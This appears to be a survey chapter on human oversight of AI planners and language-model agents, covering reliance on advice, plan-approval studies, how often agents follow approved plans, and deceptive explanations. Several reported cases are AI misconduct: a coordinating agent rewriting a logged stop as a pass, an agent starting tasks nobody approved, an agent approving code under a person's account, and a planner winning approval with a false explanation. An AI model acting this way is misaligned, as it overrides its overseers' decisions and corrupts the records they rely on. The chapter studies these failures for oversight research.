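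Confidence alone gave them no reason to reject a recommendation, because one that is right 60 per cent of the time is still more likely to be right than the only alternative. They could use it only to decide where to look harder. In an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots received advice about ice on their aircraft that was right just 25 per cent of the time when confidence was low, so rejecting low-confidence advice was usually correct. Pilots who saw the confidence levels accepted less wrong advice, although some also rejected low-confidence advice that was right.

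### Good and bad advice on a labour ward

Students in a laboratory may not behave as experienced supervisors do. In *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care*, Gombolay, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested 24 nurses and doctors in a detailed simulation of a hospital's labour ward. Each played the resource nurse, who assigns nurses to patients and moves patients between rooms.

A program had learned to make these decisions from more than 3,000 choices by seven other resource nurses. When giving good advice, it recommended the action it ranked highest. For bad advice, the researchers had it recommend the lowest-ranked action, which was often impossible, such as moving a patient into an occupied room. Sometimes they limited it to the lowest-ranked possible action, such as giving a new patient to a nurse who was already busy. Participants heard the advice from either a small humanoid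 robot or a computer, and accepted or rejected each suggestion.

| Advice | Accepted | Rejected | Compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good, from the robot | 188 | 20 | 90.4% |
| Good, from the computer | 176 | 27 | 86.7% |
| Bad, from the robot | 26 | 178 | 12.7% |
| Bad, from the computer | 21 | 193 | 9.8% |

Overall, the nurses and doctors accepted 89 per cent of the good advice and rejected 89 per cent of the bad, with no significant differences between the robot and the computer. Gombolay and colleagues do not mention any explanations given with the advice, so people evidently judged it from their own knowledge and what they could see of the ward. They answered about two seconds after the advice ended, and slightly more slowly when it was bad.

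The task made bad advice unusually easy to recognise. Anyone who could see that a room was occupied would reject a plan to put a second patient in it. The advice in each ten-minute session was also either all good or all bad, so after a few absurd suggestions a participant could reject the rest with little thought. A planner that is usually right but occasionally makes a plausible mistake would be a harder test.

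People who had just had two sessions of good advice from the computer accepted 17.6 per cent of its bad suggestions, compared with 6.7 per cent for people in their second session of bad advice. The paper calls this difference significant, but only a one-sided test supports that (the two-sided *p* value would be about 0.07). The result fits the concern that a planner's good record can make its later mistakes harder to catch.

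### Explanations that raise agreement with wrong answers

Research on AI advice outside planning has tested explanations on many more people. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out a common flaw in earlier studies that found explanations helpful. In those studies, the AI alone was more accurate than people were, with or without its help. For example, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51 per cent accuracy alone and 75 per cent with the AI's help, but the AI alone reached 87 per cent. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have improved their score.

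Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples where the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was usually highlighted words that supported the AI's answer, and for the logic questions it was a short written argument.

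People who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better than people alone or the AI alone on all three tasks. Adding explanations did not significantly improve their performance. On the beer reviews, for instance, average accuracy was 89 per cent without explanations and 88 per cent with them.

This average combined two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people found its mistakes obvious and learned to rely on it less.

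Bansal and colleagues then tried to reduce people's agreement with wrong answers. When the AI's confidence was low, it also explained its second most likely answer, for example by highlighting the most negative sentence in a review it had called positive. People agreed with the AI less often then, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The researchers point out that someone who becomes suspicious of the AI's answer still has to find the right one.

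This matters even more for plans. The vehicle experiments offered only two options, so anyone who rejected the wrong plan chose the right one. A rescue commander who rejects the robot's route has to think of another or ask for one, and may approve a doubtful plan for lack of an alternative.

People's opinions were a poor guide to whether the explanations worked. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent of those who saw expert explanations that adapted to the AI's confidence found the AI's help useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence, but the first group was no more accurate. Fouilhé and colleagues' family-afternoon experiment found a similar gap between ratings and results, but it included no deliberately wrong advice, so it did not test overreliance.

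### The cost of checking

A supervisor who accepts a wrong plan may have made a reasonable decision about where to put their effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) develops this idea with mazes in which an AI predicts the correct exit. Large mazes are hard to solve alone, but an explanation can reduce the work involved. The paper argues that explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking the AI's answer take less effort than solving the task.

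Suppose an AI is asked to find the exit of a maze. If it only names an exit, a person has to solve the maze to check the answer. If it also draws a path, they can follow the line and look for places where it crosses a wall. A general statement that the AI examined many paths would sound reassuring but wouldn't help them check the answer.

The same reasoning can be put as a simple calculation. Let *p* be the chance that a plan is wrong, L the loss if the supervisor approves a wrong plan, *k* the cost of checking the justification, and *d* the share of wrong plans that the check would catch. Checking is better than approving the plan unread if

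*k* < *p* × *d* × L.

Suppose one plan in ten is wrong, approving a wrong plan loses 50 units, and working out a plan from scratch takes effort worth 8 units. Approving everything loses 5 units per plan on average, so working out each plan again isn't worth the effort. If a justification lets the supervisor catch 80 per cent of wrong plans for 2 units of effort, the average total falls to 3 units, 2 for checking and 1 for the mistakes that still get through. If the justification takes as much effort to read but doesn't help the supervisor catch any mistakes, the total rises to 7, and the supervisor would do better to ignore it.

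This explains much of the evidence. The highlighted words in a beer review take little effort to read, but they support the AI's answer whether or not it is right, so *d* is low. The nurses needed no justification because they could check a room assignment almost immediately. Mercado's operators had messages that the agent had not taken into account, and they could see from its reasoning where to check it against those messages.

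The calculation also predicts that people will check a reliable planner less. If only one plan in fifty is wrong, the check in the example saves 0.8 units but uses 2. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues that fits this prediction. Transparency helped people reject wrong recommendations when they knew the advice was less reliable, but not when they knew it was highly reliable, possibly because they no longer examined the information closely. Higher stakes have the opposite effect. In the 2023 experiment on decision risk, people checked more and rejected more wrong advice when the risk was high.

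The students who saw the program's full calculations fit this pattern less well. A quarter of its recommendations were wrong and the errors were visible in its charts, yet the students rejected hardly any more of them. They may have used the chart only to confirm a recommendation quickly. A missing symbol is also harder to notice than a wrong one, because people have to compare the chart with the map to see that it is missing. A planner could make that comparison for them by listing the conditions on the map that it left out of its calculation.

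To be useful, a justification must contain claims that the supervisor can check against evidence other than the planner's own account, with less effort than planning the task again. A recent photograph of a fallen wall would be such evidence, but the robot's own map would not.

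## Does human approval improve the plans of language-model agents?

Many language-model agents ask the user to approve a plan before they act. This helps only if the user can find the plan's faults and correct them without adding new ones.

### What users can do with a plan

Coding agents, which write and change software, often have a separate plan mode. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes how it works in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The agent reads the relevant files and traces how parts of the program depend on each other, then drafts a plan that lists the files it would change and describes the changes. The developer can approve the plan or type an objection and get a new version. Some tools also let developers edit the plan themselves.

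*Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit et al., 2024) presents HULA, a coding agent that the software company Atlassian built for its own engineers. HULA first lists the files that need changing, and the engineer can correct the list. It then proposes a change to each file, such as adding tests for a certain function. The engineer can edit these proposals or give HULA further instructions for rewriting them. HULA writes the code only after the engineer approves the plan.

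Users can also take over part of the work. In Cocoa, a research system that Felder and colleagues discuss, the user and the agent share one plan, and the user decides who does each step. This demands much more of the user than approving a plan with one click, because they need to know what to write when they edit a step and have to do any step they take over.

### Six everyday tasks

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether users improve an agent's work by getting involved. In a simulation, 248 participants used an agent to exchange currency, pay a credit card bill, book a television repair, set alarms, book flights and plan a trip to Japan. The agent's plans for the first three tasks had faults, while the other three were correct.

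About half of the participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. The others had to use it as written. Within each half, some people could also step in during execution, where they could approve each action, give feedback or specify a different action. The four groups had these average results:

| | No involvement | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
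| Participants | 63 | 64 | 61 | 60 |
| Plan quality (out of 5) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Execution accuracy | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Calibrated trust in the plan | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Calibrated trust in the result | 66% | 65% | 64% | 65% |

The researchers rated a plan 5 for quality if it covered every requirement and all necessary details. They counted a user's trust in a plan as calibrated if the user trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted a lower-rated one. They counted trust in the result as calibrated if the user trusted a correct result or distrusted a wrong one. For trust in the result, they excluded cases where the user's edits had made the plan worse.

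People involved in both stages had the highest execution accuracy, but none of the differences in average accuracy or trust was statistically significant. Editing significantly lowered plan quality. The real drop may be larger, because the researchers excluded four people for producing more than three low-quality plans, which only people who could edit could have done.

The alarm task shows the harm most clearly. The original plan was correct, and the agent got the right result 95 per cent of the time when nobody intervened. When people could edit the plan but not step in later, this fell to 75 per cent.

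### How a plausible plan misled people

Results differed greatly between tasks, which the averages do not show. In the table below, the share of people who trusted each plan is derived from the calibrated-trust scores of the two groups that could not edit the plan.

| Task | Quality of the agent's plan | People who trusted it | Correct results with no involvement | Correct results with involvement in both stages |
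| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange currency | 2 | 84% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay credit card | 3 | 84% | 78% | 75% |
| Book repair | 3 | 94% | 44% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 96% | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5 | 85% | 98% | 90% |
| Plan trip | 5 | 81% | 6% | 22% |

On average, people trusted 87 per cent of the correct plans and 87 per cent of the flawed ones, so their sensitivity (d′) to the difference was about zero.

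The currency task shows how a wrong plan could look right. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan put both transactions in one step, but the software turned each main step into exactly one action, so the agent made only one transaction. People could find the fault only by remembering this rule, because the wording itself was correct. A tutorial had explained the rule, and participants who could edit the plan had a button for splitting a step, yet at most 13 per cent of these participants got the right result. One participant commented that the plans "look nice" and left no room for improvement.

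The trust scores also exaggerate people's mistakes. The researchers asked people whether carrying out the plan could give a correct outcome, but judged their answers by the quality of the plan. Trusting the credit card plan therefore counted as a mistake, although the agent got the right result 78 per cent of the time. People who trusted the trip plan were marked correct, even though it nearly always led to a wrong result because the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The currency plan is the clearest case of misplaced trust, since it never worked unless someone edited it.

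Stepping in during execution raised the success rate on the trip task from 6 to 23 per cent for people who could not edit the plan, but most people still allowed the wrong itinerary.

People who could edit the plans also reported more mental demand and frustration, and they were less confident in the plans. Their lower confidence did not help them recognise which plans had faults.

### Which findings depend on a weak planner

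The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that was already outdated when the study appeared. Newer models make far fewer planning mistakes. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, by a separate team (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026), compared the plans three models wrote for the same 200 questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans and another 16 that the software could not read. GPT-4o-mini produced 28 faulty plans, and GPT-5-mini produced five.

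Letting users edit plans becomes less useful as the planner improves, because fewer plans have faults to fix and users can spoil the correct ones. Among people who could step in during execution, those who could also edit the plan got the right result about 9 percentage points more often when the original plan had a fault, but 3 points less often when it was correct. Editing improved accuracy overall because half of the plans had faults. If these effects stayed the same, editing would reduce overall accuracy once fewer than about a quarter of the plans had faults. This is a rough estimate, because editing had a statistically significant effect on accuracy in only two tasks, raising it in the currency task and lowering it in the alarm task.

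The results on trust depend less on how often the planner errs, because everyone received the same six initial plans, but they may depend on the kind of error. A stronger planner is less likely to combine two transactions into one step, but it can still lack a fact that nobody gave it. One developer told Felder and colleagues about a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction, which another team had documented deep in its own wiki. A user would not have found this problem by reading the plan carefully.

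### Editing a plan drawn as a graph

A diagram might show more clearly than prose how a plan's steps become actions. AMBIPOM, a system built by He, Kim and colleagues, draws the plan as a graph. Each box is a task for one of four specialised agents, which handle code, mathematics, web searches and common-sense reasoning. Arrows show which results each task needs. Users can run a single box to check its output, edit the graph by hand, or comment on the whole plan or a selected part. They can also have the language model merge several boxes or split one.

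Thirteen volunteers from an industrial research lab worked on four questions with AMBIPOM and four others with a simpler version that allowed only manual edits and comments on the whole plan. Each question came with a plan that could contain errors, and the volunteers had to correct the plan and find the answer. They answered 64 per cent of the questions correctly with AMBIPOM and 71 per cent with the simpler version. AMBIPOM's extra tools made editing feel less demanding but did not improve the plans.

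The researchers report that trust rose from 3.6 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale while people's checking declined, but the two ratings concern trust in different things. Before the session, participants rated whether they trusted information from language models to be accurate. Afterwards, they rated whether they trusted AMBIPOM's merge and split functions to make appropriate changes. Someone could give both ratings without having changed their mind, so the difference doesn't show that trust grew.

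The evidence that checking declined is also tentative, because the researchers observed the decline but didn't measure it. Early in the session, participants often recalculated figures or inspected the results of individual boxes. Later, as they tired and hurried to finish, they accepted answers that looked plausible. Sessions lasted between 70 and 171 minutes. Inexperience is unlikely to explain the decline, since participants had reported that they usually check a language model's answers, and most used such models constantly. The sample of 13 volunteers from one lab is too small and narrow to establish how common the decline is.

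Participants also worried about what the model would do with their comments. One said that asking it to revise the whole plan was like rolling dice. To test such revisions, the researchers damaged correct plans in known ways and told a language model how to repair them. On maths problems, plans that the model rewrote in full led to the right answer 84 per cent of the time. When it rewrote only the part that needed repair, the figure was 66 per cent if it could see the whole plan and about 55 per cent if it could see only that part.

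When the model rewrote the whole plan, it occasionally changed steps that needed no repair. A user who comments on one step may therefore have to review the entire plan again before approving it.

### Reviewing a coding agent's plan

Developers often review plans quickly. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners. Six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or simply let plans through, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. Some expected to inspect the code later or knew they could undo the changes. One said that repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Another skipped a section of a plan and later lost 30 minutes to a problem that reading it would have prevented.

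The researchers designed Waypoint to direct developers' limited attention to the parts of a plan that matter most. It has the agent list its assumptions and say which it has confirmed in the code. The agent must also explain unusual decisions, name the alternatives it rejected, and state how to test each part of the work. Detailed instructions stay hidden until the developer opens them. Developers can comment on any passage, reject an assumption, add a test or edit the text.

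Sixteen people with professional software experience each planned two new features for a bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and one with their agent's ordinary plan mode. Half used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5, and half used Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the planners were much stronger than GPT-3.5.

| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time for review and revision | 8.2 min | 18.0 min |
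| Separate comments and requests | 54 | 83 |
| Requests for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections or additions to what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Requests about the plan's presentation | 12 | 7 |
| Willingness to let the agent carry out the plan (out of 5) | 3.4 | 3.9 |

With Waypoint, people spent more of their effort on what the software should do and how to test it. The times include the agent's revision work, so people may not have read for twice as long. In seven of the 32 sessions, people approved a plan without any comment or request.

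People were significantly more willing to let the agent carry out the Waypoint plans, and 15 of the 16 felt that Waypoint helped them better understand what the agent would do. But their quiz scores did not differ significantly between the two methods. The quiz could easily have missed an improvement, because it had only three questions and two of them were about the existing program, not the plan. It is still unclear whether people were more willing because they understood the plan better or because it looked more thorough.

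Agents then carried out all 32 approved plans and made 16 further attempts with no plan. Every attempt, with or without a plan, passed all the tests of the required behaviour, so the tests could not show any benefit from approval. The tests also missed some failures, such as an attempt following an ordinary plan in which the agent stopped before building the planned web and mobile features. Tests of the displayed interface might have shown a difference between the methods.

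The researchers did not plant faults in the plans, so the study, like the rescue-map experiments, can't show whether people would have rejected a bad plan.

### What an approval rate measures

Companies that use these agents can count approvals more easily than they can judge plans. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed 663 real tasks that Atlassian's engineers gave to HULA. Their figures refer to pull requests, which are sets of code changes that engineers submit for colleagues to review.

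| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 663 | – |
| Plans generated | 527 | 79% |
| Plans approved | 433 | 82% |
| Code generated | 376 | 87% |
| Pull requests submitted | 95 | 25% |
| Pull requests merged into the product | 56 | 59% |

Engineers approved 82 per cent of the plans, but only 13 per cent of the approved plans led to code that entered the product. The rest may have included good plans that HULA turned into poor code, but other evidence suggests that many plans were incomplete. In a separate survey, only 41 per cent of participants agreed that HULA's plans matched the task accurately. When HULA worked without human help on 369 finished Atlassian tasks, it found an average of 30 per cent of the files that needed changing.

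The 82 per cent figure counts plans the engineers approved unchanged together with any they corrected first. The engineers also risked little by approving a doubtful plan, since they could still reject the code. Atlassian's *Introducing HULA* later reported about 900 merged pull requests, but that total doesn't show how many plans engineers approved or rejected.

A single approval rate is compatible with very different kinds of review. Suppose a team approves 82 of 100 plans:

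| Good plans among the 100 | Good plans approved | Bad plans approved | Quality of the review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 82 | 82 | 0 | Catches every bad plan |
| 82 | 67 | 15 | No better than chance |
| 50 | 50 | 32 | Catches about a third of bad plans |
| 50 | 41 | 41 | No better than chance |

The approval rate is the same in every row, but the number of bad plans approved ranges from 0 to 41. The everyday-task experiment, where people trusted correct and flawed plans equally often, resembles the bottom row. To find out which row describes its own reviewers, a company would need to know which plans were bad. It could have experts assess a sample, or add some plans with known faults and count how many the reviewers approve.

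Developers' accounts suggest that inattentive approval is common, at least for individual actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about the requests that agents make while they work, such as permission to run a command. Of these, 64 per cent said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For each type, the share ranged from 21 per cent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 per cent for using the internet or connected tools.

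Developers who reviewed code carefully were not reliably more careful with these requests. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to often approve actions without close review (70 per cent) than those who did not know of such problems (43 per cent). This gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents.

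Volunteers reported these habits themselves, and quick approval can be sensible for a familiar, harmless command. The survey also did not cover how carefully developers review whole plans. They may take more care with those, since 34 per cent gave their agents a lot of independence in planning, the lowest share for any activity.

Usage records suggest that people can supervise an agent without approving each action. Wu and colleagues cite a report on millions of sessions that Anthropic, the maker of Claude Code, published in February 2026. Experienced users more often let the agent act without asking for approval, but they also interrupted it more often. Fewer manual approvals may therefore mean that people are watching the agent's work instead of its requests, or that some have stopped paying attention. Wu and colleagues suggest that future studies measure attention directly to find out.

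## Do agents carry out the plans that people approved?

Reviewing a plan is worthwhile only if the agent then follows it. This is rarely in doubt with a classical planner, because its plan is a list of actions and the program that controls the robot takes each action from that list. The robot may fail at an action, such as getting through a gap, but it won't perform one that isn't on the list.

A language-model agent's plan is a piece of text. Before each step, the model reads the plan along with the error messages, file contents and earlier actions that have built up since, then writes its next action. Usually nothing forces that action to match the plan, so Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) call such plans "advisory" in *From Plan to Action*.

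### Checking the plan in place of the code

Many developers assume that the agent follows its plan. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. When reviewing an agent's finished work, the developers relied heavily on the plan and judged the code by how good the plan looked, because a plan takes much less effort to read. One looked only at the plan and the result, and said of the agent, "I don't care what it does in between." Few watched an agent while it worked. One developer, however, read and approved every line of code.

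Some developers had good reason to doubt that agents carry out approved plans. One who relied on plans had seen agents make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one. Another said that after 30 minutes to an hour, agents started doing things nobody had asked for.

Twelve of the 17 developers interviewed worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which offer fewer chances to depart from a plan. The interviews also can't establish how often the developers' assumptions are wrong.

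### How often agents keep to their plans

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested whether three models followed their own plans. None of the models was among the strongest of 2026. Each model wrote a plan, then worked through the task one action at a time with the plan in view. No person reviewed the plans. A rule-based program compared the planned steps with the agent's actions and counted a plan as kept only if it could match every step in order, allowing extra actions in between.

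| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated household chores (ALFWorld) | 27% | 24% | 22% |
| Using websites (Mind2Web) | 45% | 36% | 28% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 25% | 24% | 12% |
| Using websites (WebArena) | 68% | 42% | 61% |

The paper's summary gives a range of 22 to 45 per cent for the first three sets of tasks, but this range excludes Gemma's 12 per cent on software.

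Agents followed longer plans less often. On the household chores, they followed 37 to 50 per cent of plans with four or five steps, but 5 to 21 per cent of those with six or seven. Some decline is inevitable when the test requires agents to follow every step in order. An agent with a 90 per cent chance of following each step would complete 59 per cent of five-step plans and 35 per cent of ten-step plans.

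The percentages are also rough, because the program's verdicts on a sample of 100 household runs agreed only modestly with those of two human annotators (κ = 0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The annotators agreed with each other about as little (0.35), so a supervisor who reads the full record may still be unsure whether the agent followed its plan.

A language model scored the quality of each plan from 0 to 3. DeepSeek's plans for the household chores averaged 2.84, but the agent completed only 48 per cent of the chores. The correlation between a plan's score and the agent's success never exceeded 0.18 for any planning method tested on these chores. The true correlation may be stronger, because most plans scored close to the maximum, but a plan that reads well still seems to be weak evidence that the agent will do the work correctly.

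Oota and colleagues also had a language model score plan adherence, using a rubric adapted from *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025). That rubric gives full marks to an agent that needed to replan and then followed its revised plan exactly. This is a fair way to judge an agent's competence, but a supervisor who approved the original plan may never have seen the revised one.

### What a supplied plan changes

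An agent can also match its plan by coincidence. Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, gave agents tasks with two useful records, A and B, which they could read in either order. One version of the plan put A first and another put B first. In customer-service tasks for a shop, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna chose A this often:

| Plan | Chose A |
| --- | --- |
| A first | 90.9% |
| No plan | 84.9% |
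| B first | 0.3% |

Removing the A-first plan changes the figure by only 6 points, which could suggest that the agent pays little attention to plans. Li and colleagues call this mistake the default trap. Replacing the A-first plan with the B-first plan changes the figure by 90.6 points, which is the sum of two differences:

(90.9 − 84.9) + (84.9 − 0.3) = 6.0 + 84.6.

Across two models and three kinds of task, switching the priority changed how often agents chose A by 67 to 99 points. But agents without a plan chose A 63 to 98 points less often when the researchers merely reversed the customer's list of orders or reservations. A supervisor who sees an agent do what its plan called for therefore can't tell whether the plan was the reason. A better test is to ask for something the agent wouldn't otherwise do.

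The agents in Li and colleagues' study followed their plans much more closely than those in Oota and colleagues' study. But Li and colleagues looked at one early choice, while Oota and colleagues required the agent to complete every step in order.

Following the plan's priority did not reliably improve the outcome. In 1,080 complete runs of 40 tasks, success rates with a plan ranged from 19.4 percentage points below the rate without one to 8.3 points above it. For the customer-service tasks, the uncertainty interval for every difference included or touched zero, so the plans could have helped or harmed. A large effect would have been surprising, since the two versions differed only in which useful record came first.

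Both studies rely partly on language-model judges. In the complete runs, GPT-5.4 mini wrote the plans, simulated the customers and judged some of the success criteria, while ordinary software checked the rest. Li and colleagues acknowledge that giving one model several roles could produce related errors.

### Why a plan can lose its influence

As a task goes on, the plan makes up a shrinking share of the model's input. *Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) compared the internal state of the model Llama 3.1 with and without the exchange in which it had written its plan. The difference shrank by a factor of 4.1 between the first and second actions after the plan. This doesn't prove that the model forgot the plan, because the two histories also differed in length and structure, and the model's later reasoning could repeat parts of the plan. In another model, Qwen3, the difference grew over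 time.

Repeating the plan during a run can help. Liu and colleagues studied 21,120 runs of a coding agent under eight sets of instructions. The standard set contained a four-part plan: read the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. Repeating this plan every five steps raised the success rates of all four models they tested.

An agent needs to know what it has already done and found, as well as the plan. Long tasks can produce more text than a model can read, so software deletes older messages. In a separate test by Mehta and Datta, deleting them cut the success rate from 57 to 22 per cent. The rate was 21 per cent when the software kept the plan and deleted the rest.

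### Which departures matter

Liu and colleagues scored compliance with a formula instead of a language-model judge:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3).

Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out, and order is the share it carried out in the right sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent adds phases that aren't in the plan. The first row below applies the formula to a common departure from the plan, and the last two are real runs from the paper.

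| What the agent did | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the plan and also ran the project's existing tests | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| Tried to reproduce the bug before reading the code | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Never reproduced the bug or tested the fix | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |

The first two scores are almost the same, even though running the existing tests is good practice and both of the real runs failed to fix the bug. The score therefore doesn't show whether a departure from the plan is helpful or harmful. Skipping a phase can be sensible. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug on easy problems and followed the plan more closely on hard ones.

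A departure from the plan matters to a supervisor if it changes something their approval depended on, such as the result, the cost, the side effects or the evidence that the work is correct. If a search tool fails and the agent finds the same document with another tool, the supervisor has lost nothing. If the rescue robot steps around fresh rubble, the commander probably won't mind, but they will if the robot blocks the corridor that the medical team needs.

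Knowing why an agent departed from its plan isn't enough to tell whether the departure was harmless. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that responded to a failure by running its problems one at a time. This changed how the agent set the random numbers for each problem, and so altered the experiment, even though it looked like routine recovery.

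### Stating what the approval covers

A plan can state what the agent is and isn't allowed to do. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites a pilot experiment by Qu and colleagues with 76 pairs of harmless tasks. The coding agent went beyond the request in 17 per cent of runs without such a statement, and in none when the instructions ended with one. The pilot tested only one agent with one model, but it was a controlled comparison, which few of these remedies have had.

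Acceptance criteria, which state how to tell whether the work is done, are harder to write. Abdo and Brom had a second agent review each specification, plan and task list against a fixed list of defects. In 15 of 20 documents, the first review reported a problem serious enough to block the work. Nobody verified that the reported problems were real, but common ones included criteria too subjective to check and tests that couldn't run as written.

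The project's existing tests are not a sufficient criterion, although some developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated them as one. Sun and colleagues made 500 changes that contradicted the programs' documentation, and every change passed the existing tests. A supervisor who cares about a particular behaviour needs a criterion for it in the plan.

Ordinary software can also enforce the order of the steps by giving them to the model one at a time. With DeepSeek, the best such method in Oota and colleagues' study raised success from 48 to 92 per cent on the household chores and from 36 to 44 per cent on the software tasks. The method that reached 92 per cent carries out several plans and keeps the best result, but an ordinary agent given three attempts still did worse. Enforcing the order doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes. When plans were divided into subgoals, agents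 completed every step of only 30 to 41 per cent of the household plans within the action limit.

### Comparing the record with the plan

Abdo and Brom studied their own use of Claude Code on nine pieces of work, including software, books and their paper. Each approved task listed the files the agent could change. After each group of tasks, a coordinating agent compared the files with an earlier inventory and was supposed to stop if it found an undeclared change.

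Of 247 checks, 11 reported undeclared changes. Six came from a file-syncing program, three from changes the coordinating agent made outside any task, mostly at the authors' request, and one from a test command. Only one came from an agent carrying out a task. The coordinating agent stopped the work in four of the 11 cases. In another, it recorded a stop, then seconds later ran a script to change the entry to a pass. The script edited the wrong line, so the stop stayed in the log, but the work continued.

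The true number of undeclared changes was higher, because the coordinating agent recorded some as acceptable. The study also had no comparison without the checks, so it can't show what they prevented. It does show the weakness of having a model run a check, judge the result and write the record, even without any intent to mislead. Abdo and Brom suggest that ordinary software should do all three, with a stop that the model can't override, but they have not tested this.

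Even an accurate record may be too long for a supervisor to read. Sun and colleagues tested whether language models could find the important parts, using 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. Eight models saw only the record before the objection, and cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34 to 55 per cent of sessions. Every model improved when the record grouped each request with the actions and replies that followed it, raising the range to 37 to 61 per cent. A fixed rule scored the citations, while two language models judged whether the eight models had understood the decision. Even the best model cited no correct evidence in 39 per cent of sessions, so it could direct a supervisor's attention but not replace their review.

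### Asking for approval again

Sun and colleagues also built a review tool for the coding agent Codex. It checks for important choices the plan leaves open, for changes to the plan that need disclosure or new approval, and for conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. In one case, the plan was to improve both accuracy and recall, but it didn't specify which mattered more. Codex asked the user, who chose accuracy. In the case of the altered random numbers, Codex told the user about the change and restored the original method.

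Codex revealed the problem in all five cases the researchers tried with the tool, and in none without it. But they chose cases that contained a problem, so the results don't show how often the tool would interrupt someone needlessly. Interruptions can lead people to supervise less closely. After two stops caused by the file-syncing program, Abdo and Brom told their agent to carry on without asking at each step.

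A request for approval also needs a clear answer. In one of Abdo and Brom's book projects, the agent asked whether to keep a chapter's figures or replace them. It treated a vague reply about redoing "the changes related to the author, etc." as consent and added four tasks to the approved list. The reviewing agent warned that nobody had approved them, but the coordinating agent edited the tasks and started them within two minutes. The authors later objected and had the figures restored.

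The approval must also come from a person. Abdo and Brom cite a study of a financial technology start-up that required someone other than the author to review each code change. Of the 263 changes merged under this rule, 71 were approved only by an agent using the technical lead's account.

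## Can a planner learn to please its supervisor instead of serving the task?

A planner can win approval by finding a better plan or by changing what the supervisor believes about the plan. Model reconciliation restricts the second method by requiring every correction given to the supervisor to agree with the planner's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues warn that a planner without this rule could deceive people.

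### A false explanation can be shorter

Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, describe a rescuer whose roundabout route puzzles a teammate with an old map. Rubble blocks the direct route in several places, and a true explanation has to mention all of them. It would be quicker to claim falsely that a door at the start of that route is blocked.

Suppose the door leads to a hall with three passages to the target. On the commander's map, the routes through them take five, six and seven moves. But rubble blocks all three, so the robot takes a nine-move detour that is open on both maps.

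| Corrections to the commander's map | Cost of the robot's route | Cost of the best route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9 | 5 |
| The first passage is blocked | 9 | 6 |
| The first and second passages are blocked | 9 | 7 |
| All three passages are blocked | 9 | 9 |
| The door is blocked (false) | 9 | 9 |

The false correction makes the robot's route optimal on the commander's map, which is all the formal condition requires. It is also the shortest explanation in the table, so a search for the smallest set of corrections would choose it if the rule didn't exclude it. The commander would then approve the right route but believe that nobody can enter the hall, and so might not send anyone there to look for survivors.

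True explanations can also leave the commander badly informed. Suppose the detour crosses a cracked floor that can support the robot but not a person. The crack doesn't affect the robot's choice of route, so a minimally complete explanation leaves it out, and the commander may later send a medic the same way. This is another case of lying by omission, although Sreedharan and colleagues mostly use "lie" for information the planner knows to be false.

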